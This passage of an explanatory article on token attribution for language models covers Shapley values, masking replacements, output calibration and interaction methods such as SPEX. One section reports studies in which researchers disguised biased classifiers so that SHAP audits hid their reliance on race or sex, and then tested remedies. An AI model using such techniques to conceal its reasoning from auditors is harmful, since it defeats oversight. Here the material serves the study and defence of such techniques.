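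In the SHAP experiments, the disguised classifiers made the same predictions as the biased originals on 91% of the held-out defendants, 80% of the loan applicants and 75% of the communities. This evidence is therefore weaker than the argument, which assumes complete agreement on real data. The attack also depended on recognizing altered rows. When the detector was poor, SHAP again ranked race first. A prompt full of underscores would be much easier to detect, and the attack on SHAP became stronger when Slack and colleagues replaced hidden values with zeros instead of typical values from the data.

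Frye and colleagues used census data to train two networks that came closer to complete agreement. They trained the first to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000, then produced the second by training it further with a penalty for changing its output when the recorded sex was changed. The second network made the same predictions as the first for 98.5% of the people and was equally accurate. Yet its Shapley value for sex, averaged over the dataset, was zero under the usual method, even though it had no detector for altered rows.

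Neither experiment measured how often Shapley values go wrong when nobody is trying to hide anything. Frye and colleagues tested this on synthetic data with a known correct explanation. Each of the 10,000 rows had 20 numbers. In 99% of the rows, all 20 were noisy readings of the same hidden value, which was 0 or 1. The other 1% were outliers, in which the first five numbers were readings of the opposite value. A standard outlier detector identified the outliers perfectly, so a correct explanation of an outlier should give the five largest Shapley values to those first five numbers.

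The usual method failed for a quarter of the outliers at the lowest noise level and two-thirds at the highest. It replaced masked numbers with numbers from other rows, about half of which had the opposite hidden value. Each replacement was normal on its own but could be inconsistent with the visible numbers, so the detector flagged outliers that the masking had created. Averaging over coalitions did not remove this ordinary masking artifact, which arose without an adversary. The error rate fell sharply when the replacements followed the distribution of the masked numbers given the visible ones.

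### Value functions that stay on the data

Frye and colleagues conclude that the remedy is to change the coalition scores and keep the Shapley formula. They define the score of a coalition as the model's average output over realistic inputs that share its visible features:

f(S) = E[model output | the features in S have their actual values]

Researchers call these conditional or on-manifold values, where the manifold is the region of possible inputs that contains the real data. They never involve an unrealistic input, so two models that agree on all real data have the same Shapley values. In the census experiment, the two networks received similar explanations, and the second no longer appeared to ignore sex.

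The difficulty is having to model the data distribution. Frye and colleagues propose two ways to do this. One is to train a generative model that fills in the hidden features and can be reused for many classifiers trained on the same data. The other is to train a surrogate, a second network that receives only the visible features and learns to predict the output of the model under study. The surrogate was more accurate on all four of their datasets and needed roughly a tenth as many model evaluations, but a new one has to be trained for each model studied.

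Conditional values also give credit to features that the model doesn't use. Suppose a model outputs x₁ and ignores x₂, and the two features are jointly normal, each with mean 0 and variance 1, with a correlation of 0.85. For an input with x₁ = x₂ = 1, the conditional scores are 0 with neither feature visible, 1 with only x₁, 0.85 with only x₂, and 1 with both. Adding x₂ raises the score by 0.85 if it comes before x₁ and by 0 if it comes after, so its Shapley value is 0.425, leaving 0.575 for x₁. x₂ gets this credit because it carries information about x₁. In a prompt, "Eiffel Tower" could likewise receive credit for an answer that depends only on the word "Paris".

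Some researchers consider this an advantage because it exposes indirect reliance on a sensitive attribute, and others consider it an error. Taufiq, Blöbaum and Minorics (2023) take the second view in *Manifold Restricted Interventional Shapley Values*. They simulated the same two-feature model and found that conditional values gave the unused feature more credit than the used one for over 30% of 500 inputs, while the usual method never did. But when they changed the model outside a region meant to cover 99.9% of the data, leaving its test error at zero, the usual method gave the unused feature more credit for over half of the inputs.

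Their compromise, ManifoldShap, fills in the hidden features as the usual method does, but discards any combination outside a chosen region of realistic inputs. In the simulation, the unused feature ranked first for 4% of inputs with the original model and about 10% with the altered one. Taufiq and colleagues also repeated the attack by Slack and colleagues on the COMPAS and communities data, this time with decoys correlated with race. ManifoldShap ranked race first for most rows and never ranked a decoy first, whereas the correlation often distorted the conditional values.

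How well ManifoldShap works depends on the region. A large region lets unrealistic inputs back in, and a small one ties the values more closely to correlations in the data. A feature that the model ignores can still receive credit if it affects whether an input counts as realistic. This is why the unused feature ranked first for 4% of inputs even before anyone had altered the model.

Yeh, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Threading the Needle of On and Off-Manifold Value Functions for Shapley Explanations*, question whether conditional values are as robust as they seem. The combination of features in a coalition may be rare, so its score may depend on how the model treats inputs that hardly ever occur. Yeh and colleagues trained a network on census data to favour one sex, then altered its behaviour on unrealistic inputs while keeping over 99% of its test predictions the same. The credit for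 sex fell by more than half under conditional values estimated by sampling, and turned negative under the usual method. They also altered a surrogate in a similar way. Its error on real data barely changed, but the credit for sex again fell by more than half.

They propose to multiply each score by the density of the input, a measure of how common such inputs are:

f(S) = model output × density, both for the input with fixed replacements outside S

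Unrealistic inputs then have little influence, and the credit assigned to sex fell only slightly in the same test. The method is also faster to prepare than a surrogate. On photographs from 50 ImageNet classes, training a classifier to estimate the density took 74 seconds, while training a surrogate took 2,976 seconds.

However, the resulting values explain the product of the output and the density, which can differ greatly from the output alone. Taufiq and colleagues show this with two independent standard normal features and a model that outputs exp(x₁²/2). The density is proportional to exp(−x₁²/2 − x₂²/2), so x₁ cancels out of the product. As a result, x₁ receives a value of zero even though it is the only feature the model uses, and the credit goes to x₂.

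None of these experiments on hiding bias or restricting the inputs used text. Slack and colleagues used tables, Taufiq and colleagues used tables and synthetic data, and the other two groups also used images. The algebra holds for any set of coalition scores, so it applies unchanged to language models, but the error rates from these experiments do not. For text, the closest equivalent of a conditional value comes from filling each gap with plausible words. But about half the Shapley weight falls on prompts that lack most of their words, where the remaining words give little information about the missing ones. At the reference, no words remain, and the score becomes the model's average over whatever prompts the analyst considers typical.

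## Choosing what stands in for a missing token

None of the usual replacements erases a token perfectly, and an analyst's choice of replacement determines, intentionally or not, which question about the prompt gets answered. Deleting the price of Flight A shows how the model would answer if the user had never typed it. Replacing the price with an underscore shows how the model would answer if someone had blanked it out. Substituting other plausible prices shows how the model would answer, on average, if the flight cost something else.

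### Deletion and blocked attention

Deletion adds no foreign symbol, and it is the right test for someone who wants to shorten a prompt. But it moves every later token to an earlier position and makes the tokens on either side of the gap adjacent. Removing the hyphen from "re-sign" leaves "resign", which means nearly the opposite. Deletion can also produce a fluent sentence with a new meaning. Removing "not" from "It is not likely" gives the model the opposite claim, whereas perfect erasure would leave it uncertain.

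More often, the resulting text is malformed. Harbecke and Alt (2020), in *Considering Likelihood in NLP Classification Explanations with Occlusion and Language Modeling*, objected that occlusion often produces invalid or ungrammatical text. *Explaining Natural Language Processing Classifiers with Occlusion and Language Modeling* (2021) argues that this is a particular problem for language models because they have learned so much about syntax.

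Blocking attention avoids the shift in positions. A transformer, the type of network behind most current language models, builds its representation of each token from a weighted mixture of information from other tokens. The weights are known as attention. Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021), in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, include this method among five ways of removing text, and their supplement gives the calculation. If aⱼ is the weight on token j, and mⱼ is 0 for a hidden token and 1 for a visible one, the new weight is

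mⱼaⱼ / Σₖ mₖaₖ

If three tokens have weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, hiding the middle one raises the other two weights to about 0.71 and 0.29. The visible tokens keep their original positions.

Of all the replacements, blocking attention to the token seems closest to removing it completely. But the analyst has to block it in every layer of the network, because after one unblocked layer the neighbouring tokens already carry some of its information. The remaining sequence is also still unlike ordinary training text, which has no gaps in the middle. And the method requires access to the model's internals, which companies that sell access through an interface rarely give.

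### Padding, mask tokens, placeholders and random words

Padding tokens extend short texts to a common length so that a computer can process several texts together. The software normally blocks attention to these tokens, so a model doesn't learn to process them.

Mask tokens are a more plausible way to represent "unknown", because BERT, a language model from 2018, learned to predict the words they hid. But *Interpretation of NLP models through input marginalization* (Kim, Yi and colleagues, 2020) left the mask token out of its comparison even for a BERT classifier, because the later training that turns BERT into a classifier doesn't use it. Most generative models have no mask token.

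Any model can read a visible placeholder, such as an underscore or the word "redacted", and the placeholder keeps the tokens on either side of it apart. But it also has its own meaning, so a model trained to follow instructions might treat the prompt as a fill-in exercise or reply that information is missing. The log-odds of "A" over "B" can conceal this because they depend only on the ratio of the two probabilities. If the probabilities fall from 0.6 and 0.3 to 0.02 and 0.01, the log-odds stay the same, although the model now rarely answers with either letter. Recording p(A) + p(B) for every masked prompt is an easy way to detect such a drop.

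A random replacement token has a well-trained representation, but it rarely fits the sentence, and it adds a meaning of its own. A single draw measures the effect of one particular wrong word. Averaging over many draws removes the dependence on that word, but the average still includes the model's reaction to a sentence with nonsense in it.

### Plausible words

Kim and colleagues proposed filling the gap with words that fit. Their method, input marginalization, averages the model's prediction over every candidate word w, weighted by how likely BERT considers that word in the context:

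p(answer | token i unknown) = Σ p(answer | w in position i) × p(w | the other tokens)

They motivated it with a sentence from a film review, "It's also, clearly, great fun", which a classifier rated positive with probability 0.979. The table shows the results of replacing the comma after "clearly", with the effect of leaving it out calculated in natural log-odds.

| What replaces the comma | Probability of "positive" | Left-out effect of the comma |
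|---|---|---|
| Padding token | 0.890 | 1.75 |
| "a" | 0.977 | 0.09 |
| "not" | 0.457 | 4.01 |

A comma has almost no bearing on whether a review is favourable, yet replacing it with a padding token gives it nearly as much credit as occlusion gave the price of Flight A. Kim and colleagues explain that networks tend to be less confident about unfamiliar inputs, so unimportant tokens appear to support whatever the model predicted. Using the word "a" as the replacement removes most of this false credit.

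The word "not" also fits the sentence in place of the comma, but it adds new information and raises the comma's credit to 4.01. This hardly affects the weighted average, because BERT gave "not" a likelihood of only 0.002, so the word lowers the average probability by about 0.001. Harbecke and Alt's method samples likely replacements, and an analyst who drew only one and got "not" would badly misjudge the comma.

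The opposite failure occurs if the analyst masks "great" in the same sentence. The remaining words, "clearly" and "fun", make a favourable word likely, so the language model may well suggest "good" or "great" itself. If it returns the original word with probability q, the left-out effect on the probability scale is

(1 − q) × [p(answer | original word) − average p(answer | other words)]

At q = 0.9, "great" keeps only a tenth of the effect it would have if other words always replaced it. This is a reasonable measure of how much "great" adds to what the rest of the sentence already implies, but a misleading measure of how much the classifier relies on that word.

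Numbers pose another problem, because any plausible replacement for "200 dollars" is another price, which the model can compare with Flight B's 350 dollars. Averaging over fares of 100, 300 and 500 dollars gives the model's mean response to three known prices, which may differ from its response to an unknown price.

The result also depends on whether probabilities or log-odds are averaged. Suppose two fillers are equally likely, and the model gives the answer a probability of 0.99 with one and 0.5 with the other. The average probability is 0.745, whose log-odds are 1.07, but the average of the two log-odds is 2.30. Kim and colleagues average probabilities and then take log-odds. An analyst who explains log-odds throughout, as in the flight example, might average those directly and get a different attribution from the same model outputs.

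### Evidence for plausible words

Kim and colleagues tested input marginalization on three small sentiment classifiers and a model that judged whether one sentence follows from another. BERT's vocabulary has more than 30,000 entries, so they saved computation by skipping candidates with a likelihood below 0.00001. In 500 explanations of sentiment predictions, neutral words scored 0.053 on average with input marginalization, compared with 0.175 when a padding token replaced them. In another 100 sentences, words that people had labelled positive appeared among the ten highest-scoring tokens more often with input marginalization (an overlap of 0.72) than with padding (0.64).

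They also replaced the highest-scoring tokens one after another and measured how fast the prediction fell. The area under the resulting curve (lower is better) averaged 0.497 over 700 sentences for input marginalization, 0.517 for an unknown-word token and 0.528 for padding. The differences are modest, and the test favours their method because the replacement tokens also came from BERT. The results for neutral words are more persuasive because the labels came from people.

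Kim and colleagues stopped this test once they had replaced 20% of the tokens. BERT learned to fill gaps in mostly complete sentences, and they warn that replacing too many words degrades its predictions. This is a serious limitation for Shapley values, because about 80% of their weight falls on comparisons in which more than 20% of the tokens are masked, and the model filling the gaps has to work from unfamiliar input.

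*ReAGent* (Zhao and Shan, 2024) adapted the idea to models that generate text. The method first gives each token of the prompt a random score. It then replaces a random 30% of the tokens with predictions from RoBERTa, a relative of BERT, and records how far the probability of the model's original next token falls. The scores of the replaced tokens rise roughly in proportion to the fall, and the other scores drop by the same amount. These steps repeat until the original next token stays among the model's top three predictions when the 70% of tokens with the lowest scores are replaced.

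Every round replaces the same number of tokens, so a drop that depends only on how many are missing affects all tokens alike on average and largely cancels out of the final ranking. A Shapley calculation lacks this protection because it compares prompts with different numbers of masks. But with a fixed number of replacements, the scores describe only prompts that are 70% intact, and unlike Shapley values, they don't add up to the difference between the complete prompt and the reference.

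Zhao and Shan report that ReAGent was consistently more faithful than seven other attribution methods on six GPT and OPT models, the largest with 6.7 billion parameters. They also found that the other sources of replacement tokens they tried, including random ones, performed poorly. However, their faithfulness test randomly set parts of the token representations to zero, which never happens with natural text. The test shows that the scores predict the effects of this damage, but it is only indirect evidence that they identify what the model uses in ordinary text.

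### Unfamiliar inputs

Training on natural text only partly determines how a model responds to masked text. Hase and colleagues point out that the response also depends on accidents such as the model's random initial weights. People expect an attribution to show what the model learned, so they are misled if it partly reflects those accidents. Hase and colleagues call such explanations socially misaligned. They propose training the model on masked inputs as well, so that the inputs used for the explanation resemble its training data.

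The extent to which masking artifacts can distort an attribution is clearest in images. In *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*, Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022) hid square patches in 10,000 ImageNet photographs. They painted the patches black for a ResNet-50, a standard convolutional network. A vision transformer reads an image as a set of patches, so for that model they left the hidden ones out.

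With half the patches blacked out, the ResNet's predictions shifted towards a few classes, such as maze, crossword puzzle and carton, which resemble the mask's pattern more than the subject of the photograph. Many of its predictions also changed when the least relevant patches were removed first. Once a quarter of an image was missing, its new predictions were largely unrelated to the old ones. The vision transformer still predicted a similar range of classes, and its predictions usually stayed close to the original ones.

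Jain and colleagues then explained the ResNet's predictions with LIME, once with each of eight colours for the hidden patches. Across the 28 pairs of colours, the regions LIME ranked highest overlapped barely more than those of random explanations. When they removed the regions LIME ranked highest, the ResNet changed its answer no sooner than when they removed random ones. Retraining the ResNet with half the patches black made LIME's explanations distinguishable from random, which supports the remedy Hase and colleagues proposed.

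Removing words from a sentence may not be easier than removing objects from a picture, although Jain and colleagues say it is. Their solution for pictures drops patches from a vision transformer. Each patch carries its position, so the remaining patches stay where they were, whereas deleting a word moves every word after it. The closest counterpart for text is blocking attention to the word, which needs the same access to the model's internals.

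### Correcting the outputs

Sridhar, Xue and Wong leave the masked input as it is and correct the model's answers afterwards. Their method, MCal, takes the vector z of raw scores for the possible answers and applies a linear correction:

R(z) = Wz + b

W is a matrix and b a vector, so a question with four options needs only 20 numbers, and the model itself stays frozen. Fitting these numbers requires an intact and a masked version of each input. The target for the masked version is the answer the model gave to the intact one, and the fit minimizes cross-entropy, a standard measure that penalizes giving the target answer a low probability. The problem is convex, so the search can't get stuck at a solution that is only locally best.

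Sridhar and colleagues tested MCal in their Llama experiment on medical exam questions from two datasets, MedQA and MedMCQA. They used the string UNKWORDS as the placeholder and raised the masking rate from zero in steps of ten percentage points. Their KL measure of missingness bias is the sum of q × log(q/p) over the answers, where q and p are an answer's shares of the predictions on masked and intact inputs. If a model chose four options equally often on intact questions, then picked one of them half the time on masked ones and split the rest evenly among the other three, the bias would be about 0.14. The table compares the treatments they tested, with lower values meaning less bias.

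| Treatment | MedQA | MedMCQA |
|---|---|---|
| Placeholder, no correction | 0.161 | 0.189 |
| Deletion | 0.150 | 0.259 |
| Blocked attention | 0.027 | 0.140 |
| Placeholder, model retrained on masked inputs | 0.170 | 0.152 |
| Placeholder with MCal | 0.0009 | 0.009 |

Deletion was slightly better than the placeholder on one dataset and clearly worse on the other, so neither is a safe default. Blocking attention produced less bias than either, though much of the bias remained on MedMCQA. Retraining barely helped, although it had worked well for the ResNet. MCal reduced the bias by a factor of about 20 on one dataset and 170 on the other.

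Sridhar and colleagues recommend a separate correction for each masking rate. Suppose masking a tenth of the words lowers the log-odds of "A" by 0.1, and masking nine tenths lowers them by 2. A single correction of about 1 would overcorrect lightly masked prompts and undercorrect heavily masked ones. In their tests on brain scans, MedQA and a table of patient records, separate corrections reduced the bias more than a single one, which usually did worse than retraining.

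MCal applies whichever of its separate corrections was fitted at the nearest masking rate. In single-token occlusion, masking one player out of 49 gives a rate of 2%, and the nearest available rate is 0%. With these settings, MCal therefore treats the masked prompt as if it were intact and does not correct the artifact that a single underscore causes.

### Is the intact answer the right target?

Training the correction to reproduce the model's original answer looks wrong when the masked words mattered to that answer. If someone masks both prices and both travel times, the model should no longer prefer Flight A, and a correction that restored the preference would hide the influence of those words.

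MCal mostly avoids this if its training set contains many different questions. The correction receives only the scores for the answers, so it has no access to the original prompt. When the scores contain no trace of the lost information, the best prediction is each answer's frequency among the unmasked questions. But if an analyst fitted the correction only on masked versions of the flight prompt, every target would be the same answer. The correction would learn to give that answer whichever words were masked, so no word would be credited with influencing it.

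Even with a varied training set, the low bias figures are weaker evidence than they look. At the optimum, b makes the average corrected probability of each answer equal to that answer's share among the intact predictions. The bias measure compares almost the same quantities, except that it counts only the top answer for each input, so MCal does well on something close to what it was fitted to match. The shares can also match because errors cancel, for example if masking turned as many "A" answers into "B" as "B" answers into "A".

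Another flaw in the measure is that even a perfect eraser would not score zero. Suppose a model finds a disease in 40% of patients. With everything masked, its best guess is "healthy" every time, so the bias is log(1/0.6), or about 0.51, even though the model is handling the missing information correctly. Comparing average probabilities would avoid this, because such a model would still give "healthy" a probability of 60% on average.

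*Improving Perturbation-based Explanations by Understanding the Role of Uncertainty Calibration* (Decker, Tresp and Buettner, 2025) uses the true label as the target. The aim is to calibrate predictions on masked inputs so that, for example, 70% of the answers given with 70% confidence are correct. The paper's method, ReCalX, divides the scores by a number called the temperature, which depends on the fraction masked. The true label suits an analyst who wants to know which features carry information about the truth. Someone who wants to explain the model, including its mistakes, has more reason to use the model's own answers.

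Changing the temperature makes a model more or less confident but never changes which answer it ranks first. If masking with underscores shifts a model's answer from "A" to "B", ReCalX can therefore weaken the preference for "B" but not reverse it, whereas MCal can add a constant in favour of "A". Decker and colleagues, who tested models for tables and images but not text, found poor calibration under masking and report that ReCalX made explanations more robust.

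They also prove a bound on how far an attribution can be from the one a perfectly calibrated model would give. With probability at least 1 − δ, the mean squared difference is at most

2 × (largest calibration error) + √(8 log(1/δ))

At 95% confidence, the bound's second term alone is about 4.9. A Shapley value for a probability lies between −1 and 1, so the squared difference between two of them cannot exceed 4. The bound therefore guarantees nothing at this level, even for a model with no calibration error, and the evidence for recalibration comes from the experiments.

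The MCal experiments leave a similar gap for text. Sridhar and colleagues showed on brain scans that LIME and SHAP identify important regions more accurately after the correction. For language, they offer a case study with GPT-4o-mini, in which the correction raised the score of "hematuria" and lowered that of "suprapubic" in a question about a drug's side effects. The new scores may seem more sensible to a doctor without describing the model better, and Sridhar and colleagues call for further tests. A correction that uses only the answer scores also cannot detect an artifact specific to one token, such as a missing quotation mark.

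### Checking how much depends on the replacement

Since no replacement is neutral, a practical approach is to measure how masking affects the model's output, then check which conclusions still hold with a different replacement. This takes four steps.

1. Mask words that have no bearing on the answer, and plot the change in score against the number masked. The safest choice is filler that the analyst has added to the prompt, such as a sentence about the airport's new café. Swapping it for different filler of the same length should leave the score unchanged. If it doesn't, the words were not irrelevant.
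2. Repeat the attribution with at least three replacements that are likely to fail in different ways. Deletion shifts positions, a placeholder adds a foreign symbol, and plausible words bring in new content.
3. Use the same joining orders for every replacement. Differences between the attributions then come from the replacements and not from the luck of the sample.
4. Report which signs and which rankings hold under all of them, and give the range of values for the rest.

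The plot from the first step estimates d(k), the effect of masking k tokens, but only for filler and only while the important words are still present. A flat line up to 20 masked words is reassuring for single-token occlusion, but it is weak evidence about prompts with nearly every word masked, which carry much of the Shapley weight. A steep line is informative in both cases, because it shows that masking words irrelevant to the answer changes the score.

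If the three attributions were independent noise, each equally likely to be positive or negative, all three signs would still match for a quarter of the tokens, or about 12 in a prompt with 49 attributed tokens. A list of a dozen "robust" words would therefore be weak evidence by itself. The evidence would be stronger if the signs matched for clearly more than 12 tokens and the values were large compared with their sampling error.

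Replacements can also agree because they share a flaw. In the experiments by Jain and colleagues, explanations of the vision transformer's outputs were identical for all eight colours only because the model never received the coloured patches, so the agreement could not show that the explanations were right. The closing quotation mark from the earlier example poses the same problem in text. Deleting it or replacing it with an underscore or a random word leaves the quotation open, so all three attributions can give the mark the same large credit. A language model that fills gaps would probably restore the mark, and the credit would disappear. In that case, a majority vote among the four replacements would hide the artifact that the language model's replacement revealed.

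## How attribution methods treat tokens that act together

Once an analyst has chosen a replacement, every coalition has a score. Attribution methods convert these scores into one number per token, and they disagree most about tokens that matter only in combination.

### The score as a sum of interactions

An analyst can break any set of coalition scores into interactions. Write a(T) for the interaction of the tokens in T, the part of the score that depends on all of them being present together and on no smaller set of them. The value of a coalition is the sum of the interactions inside it:

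v(S) = Σ a(T), over all non-empty sets T contained in S

The calculation starts with single tokens, for which a({1}) = v({1}). For two tokens, a({1,2}) = v({1,2}) − a({1}) − a({2}). For a larger set, a is the set's value v minus the interactions of all the smaller sets inside it. Game theorists call these numbers Harsanyi dividends, after John Harsanyi, who described them in 1958. In the complementary game from earlier, a is 2 for the pair and 0 for each token alone. In the redundant game, a is 2 for each token alone and −2 for the pair, which cancels the double counting.

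The attributions used so far count these interactions in different ways:

- The alone effect of token i is a({i}).
- Its left-out effect is the sum of a(S) over all sets S that contain i, because masking i removes every one of those interactions.
- Its Shapley value is the sum of a(S)/|S| over the same sets, where |S| is the number of tokens in S.

A game with only one interaction works like the unanimity games described earlier, so the members of that interaction share its value equally. Additivity extends this rule to games with many interactions.

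The price of Flight A has a left-out effect of 1.88 and an alone effect of 0.25, so its interactions with other words add up to 1.63. When each interaction is divided by the number of words in it, as in the Shapley value, the sum becomes −0.06 (the Shapley value of 0.19 minus the alone effect of 0.25). The sum can change from positive to negative only if the negative interactions involve, on the whole, fewer words than the positive ones.

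### Three tokens that work only together

Suppose three tokens are worth 3 points when all of them are present and nothing otherwise, much like the words of the idiom "kick the bucket". The only nonzero interaction is a({1,2,3}) = 3. Each token has an alone effect of 0, a left-out effect of 3 and a Shapley value of 1.

The *Banzhaf value*, which John Banzhaf devised in the 1960s to measure voting power, gives a fourth answer. It averages a player's effect over all coalitions of the other players, weighting each coalition equally. Here each token adds 3 to only one of the four coalitions of the other two, so its Banzhaf value is 0.75. The three values add up to 2.25 rather than 3, which violates efficiency.

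A linear model gives the same number. If an analyst fits an intercept and one slope per token to the scores of all eight prompts, weighted equally, every slope is 0.75. The model predicts a score of 1.5 for the complete prompt, half the true value.

LIME also fits a linear model, but gives more weight to prompts with fewer masks. If each additional mask halves a prompt's weight, the slopes rise to 4/3. As the weight concentrates on prompts with at most one mask, the slopes approach 3, the effect of leaving out one token alone. ContextCite, which Cohen-Wang and colleagues introduced in 2024 to trace a model's output to its context, uses LASSO, a linear fit with a penalty on large slopes. With uniformly drawn masks, the penalty lowers the slopes to somewhat below 0.75.

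Gradient methods need a score that can change smoothly. Let x₁, x₂ and x₃ run from 0 for a masked token to 1 for a present one, and let the score be 3x₁x₂x₃. The gradient for a token is the rate at which the score changes as its x moves. When all three x have the same value t, each gradient is 3t², which connects the answers so far:

- At t = 0, the gradient is 0, the alone effect.
- At t = ½, it is 0.75, the Banzhaf value.
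- At t = 1, it is 3, the left-out effect.
- Its average from t = 0 to t = 1 is 1, the Shapley value.

Gradient times input uses the gradient at the complete prompt and gives 3. Integrated gradients (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) averages the gradient along the straight line from the reference to that prompt and gives 1.

Real models need not match this calculation. A language model reads each token as an embedding, a vector that often has thousands of numbers, and the gradient is taken with respect to those numbers. The coalition scores don't determine how the score changes between the masked and present states. For example, the score 3x₁²x₂x₃ equals the first score for all eight prompts, but integrated gradients gives the tokens 1.5, 0.75 and 0.75, and gradient times input gives them 6, 3 and 3. If the score levels off near the complete prompt, gradient times input can give zero to tokens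 that the answer depends on.

Neither gradient method masks a token, so neither puts an underscore in the model's input. But integrated gradients needs a reference embedding, such as a vector of zeros, and most points on the line between it and a token's embedding don't correspond to any token. The method therefore also gives the model unfamiliar inputs. Chaudhary and colleagues also consider gradient methods noisy in deep networks.

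Attention-based scores add up or average the attention weights a model places on each token. Using them assumes that a token matters in proportion to how much of it the model mixes into later representations. The weights are never negative, so they can't show that a token lowers the output's score. In deeper layers, the representation at one position also contains information from others. In the example, the three tokens might each receive a third of the attention, but three redundant tokens might too.

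The table compares the methods. The third column gives the share of an interaction among s tokens that each of those tokens receives.

| Method | Credit per token in the example | Share of an interaction | What it masks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single-token occlusion | 3 | All of it | One token at a time |
| Shapley value | 1 | 1/s | Coalitions of every size |
| Banzhaf value or unweighted linear fit | 0.75 | 1/2^(s−1) | Mostly about half the tokens |
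| LIME | Roughly 0.75 to 3 | Depends on the weights | Random sets of tokens |
| ContextCite | Slightly below 0.75 | Close to the Banzhaf share | Random parts of the context |
| Gradient times input | 3 for the score 3x₁x₂x₃ | All of it, for scores of this form | Nothing |
| Integrated gradients | 1 for the score 3x₁x₂x₃ | 1/s, for scores of this form | Nothing, but it needs a reference embedding |
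| Attention-based scores | Undetermined | None | Nothing |

### Transformers and additive scores

All these methods give one number per token. According to one argument, adding these numbers up is a poor fit for transformers because they can't represent an additive score.

An additive score gives each token a fixed number of points whatever else the prompt contains, so a second "good" must add as much as the first. But attention computes a weighted average. If a transformer has no information about position and its input contains only these words, two copies of "good" have identical representations in every layer. Averaging them changes nothing, so "good good" gets the same score as "good". An additive score can have this property for every word only if it gives every token zero points.

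With a start token added, repeating a word has some effect, but each copy has less effect than the one before. If a single attention layer weights all tokens equally, the start token has a value of 0, and "good" has a value of 1, then one, two and three copies of "good" give averages of 1/2, 2/3 and 3/4.

This argument compares prompts of different lengths, whereas an attribution compares masked versions of one prompt. If underscores replace the masked tokens, the length stays constant and the same layer can be additive. Suppose it averages two tokens with values of 4 and 2, and an underscore has a value of 0. The score is 0 with both tokens masked, 2 with only the first present, 1 with only the second and 3 with both, so there is no interaction. If masked tokens are deleted instead, the first token alone scores 4, the second alone scores 2, and both together still score 3. If an empty prompt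 scores 0, the interaction is 3 − 4 − 2 = −3. Whether two tokens interact can therefore depend on how they are masked, even in the same model.

Shapley values also don't assume that the model is additive, since they divide up the total in any game. The argument is still a reason not to use a sum of credits to predict the score of a partly masked prompt. In the three-token example, two tokens have Shapley values that add up to 2, but the score with only those two present is 0. An analyst can measure how large such errors are for a real prompt.

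### Methods that report interactions

Interaction indices give credit to sets of tokens as well as to single tokens. The Shapley interaction index of a set S adds up the interactions of all sets T that contain S, each divided by |T| − |S| + 1. In the example, it gives 3 to the whole set, 3/2 to each pair and 1 to each token. These values add up to 10.5, more than the 3 points available.

Other indices keep the total at 3 by limiting the size of the sets. With a limit of two tokens, the Shapley–Taylor index gives 1 to each pair and 0 to each single token. Faith-Shap, which fits the best approximation of the score under Shapley weights, gives 1.5 to each pair and −0.5 to each single token. The "interaction" of two tokens is therefore ambiguous unless the analyst names the index.

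Cost is another obstacle. A text of 1,000 tokens has almost half a million pairs and 166 million triples, and the usual software can handle only about 20 inputs. Kang, Butler and colleagues (2025), in *SPEX*, search for the important interactions without trying them all. They assume that only a few interactions matter and that these involve few tokens, then work with the Fourier coefficients of the score:

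F(T) = (1/2ⁿ) Σ (−1)^|S∩T| f(S), over all coalitions S

For a non-empty set of tokens T, F(T) is half the difference between the mean score of prompts that contain an even number of T's tokens and the mean score of those that contain an odd number. The Banzhaf value of a single token i is −2F({i}).

Fourier coefficients are less sensitive to noise than Harsanyi dividends. The dividend of a ten-token set adds and subtracts 1,024 scores, so if each score had an independent error with a standard deviation of 0.1, the dividend's error would have a standard deviation of 3.2. A Fourier coefficient averages scores, which reduces such errors.

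SPEX scores the model on carefully chosen groups of masks. Each group sorts the coefficients into bins, usually 256 in these experiments, and each bin's value is the sum of its coefficients. Because few coefficients are large, many bins contain only one large coefficient. Kang and colleagues then shift the masks in fixed patterns, which flips the sign of a coefficient depending on which tokens it involves. The sequence of flips identifies those tokens, much as an error-correcting code recovers a message from a noisy signal.

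SPEX was tested on film reviews with DistilBERT, a small classifier, and on two question-answering datasets with Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct. Faithfulness is measured by R², which compares predicted and actual scores over 10,000 random masks per input. R² is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for always guessing the average. The numbers of model calls in the table are approximate.

| Input | Model calls | SPEX | LIME | SHAP |
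|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reviews, 8–15 words | 16,000–22,000 | 1.00 | 0.83 | 0.62 |
| Reviews, 128–255 words | 31,000–35,000 | 0.82 | 0.63 | −3.94 |
| Reviews, 1,024–2,047 words | 43,000 | 0.71 | 0.59 | −17.31 |
| DROP, 512–1,023 words | 39,000–43,000 | 0.55 | 0.46 | −0.23 |
| HotpotQA, 64–127 sentences | 28,000–31,000 | 0.63 | 0.53 | −0.31 |

The perfect result for short reviews is unsurprising, because eleven words form only 2,048 different prompts, few enough to score them all. The advantage over LIME for longer inputs is better evidence that interactions matter, although it is small for the longest texts in DROP.

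SHAP's negative results don't prove that its Shapley values were wrong. Kang and colleagues point out that Shapley values add up to the right total but aren't designed to predict the scores of partly masked prompts. Even the exact Shapley values of the three-token example have an R² of −0.90, because they predict 1 or 2 points for prompts that score 0. The best linear fit has an R² of 0.43. For long reviews, estimation error may have made SHAP's results worse.

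R² also barely measures how well a method predicts scores for nearly complete prompts. About 95% of random masks for a 1,000-word review hide between 469 and 531 words, so the reviews in the test are missing about half their words. An analyst who wants to know what one word does in the complete review has to test that separately.

Interactions can still show what single-token credits miss. In "Her acting never fails to impress", SHAP gives positive credit to both "never" and "fails", whereas SPEX identifies the double negative as a pair. Kang and colleagues changed the trolley problem, a well-known moral puzzle, so that the trolley was heading away from the five people. GPT-4o mini was wrong 92.1% of the time, answering that one should pull the lever. SHAP attributed this mainly to the two occurrences of "trolley". SPEX found a negative interaction that combined both occurrences with "pulling"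 and "lever", which suggests that the model was responding to the familiar version of the puzzle.

When Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct was given the same puzzle, SPEX gave negative credit to many words in the last sentence, which warned of physical strain for someone who hadn't stretched. Deleting that sentence raised the model's accuracy from 11.8% to 20.8%. This is useful evidence for the attribution because the shortened puzzle was still ordinary text.

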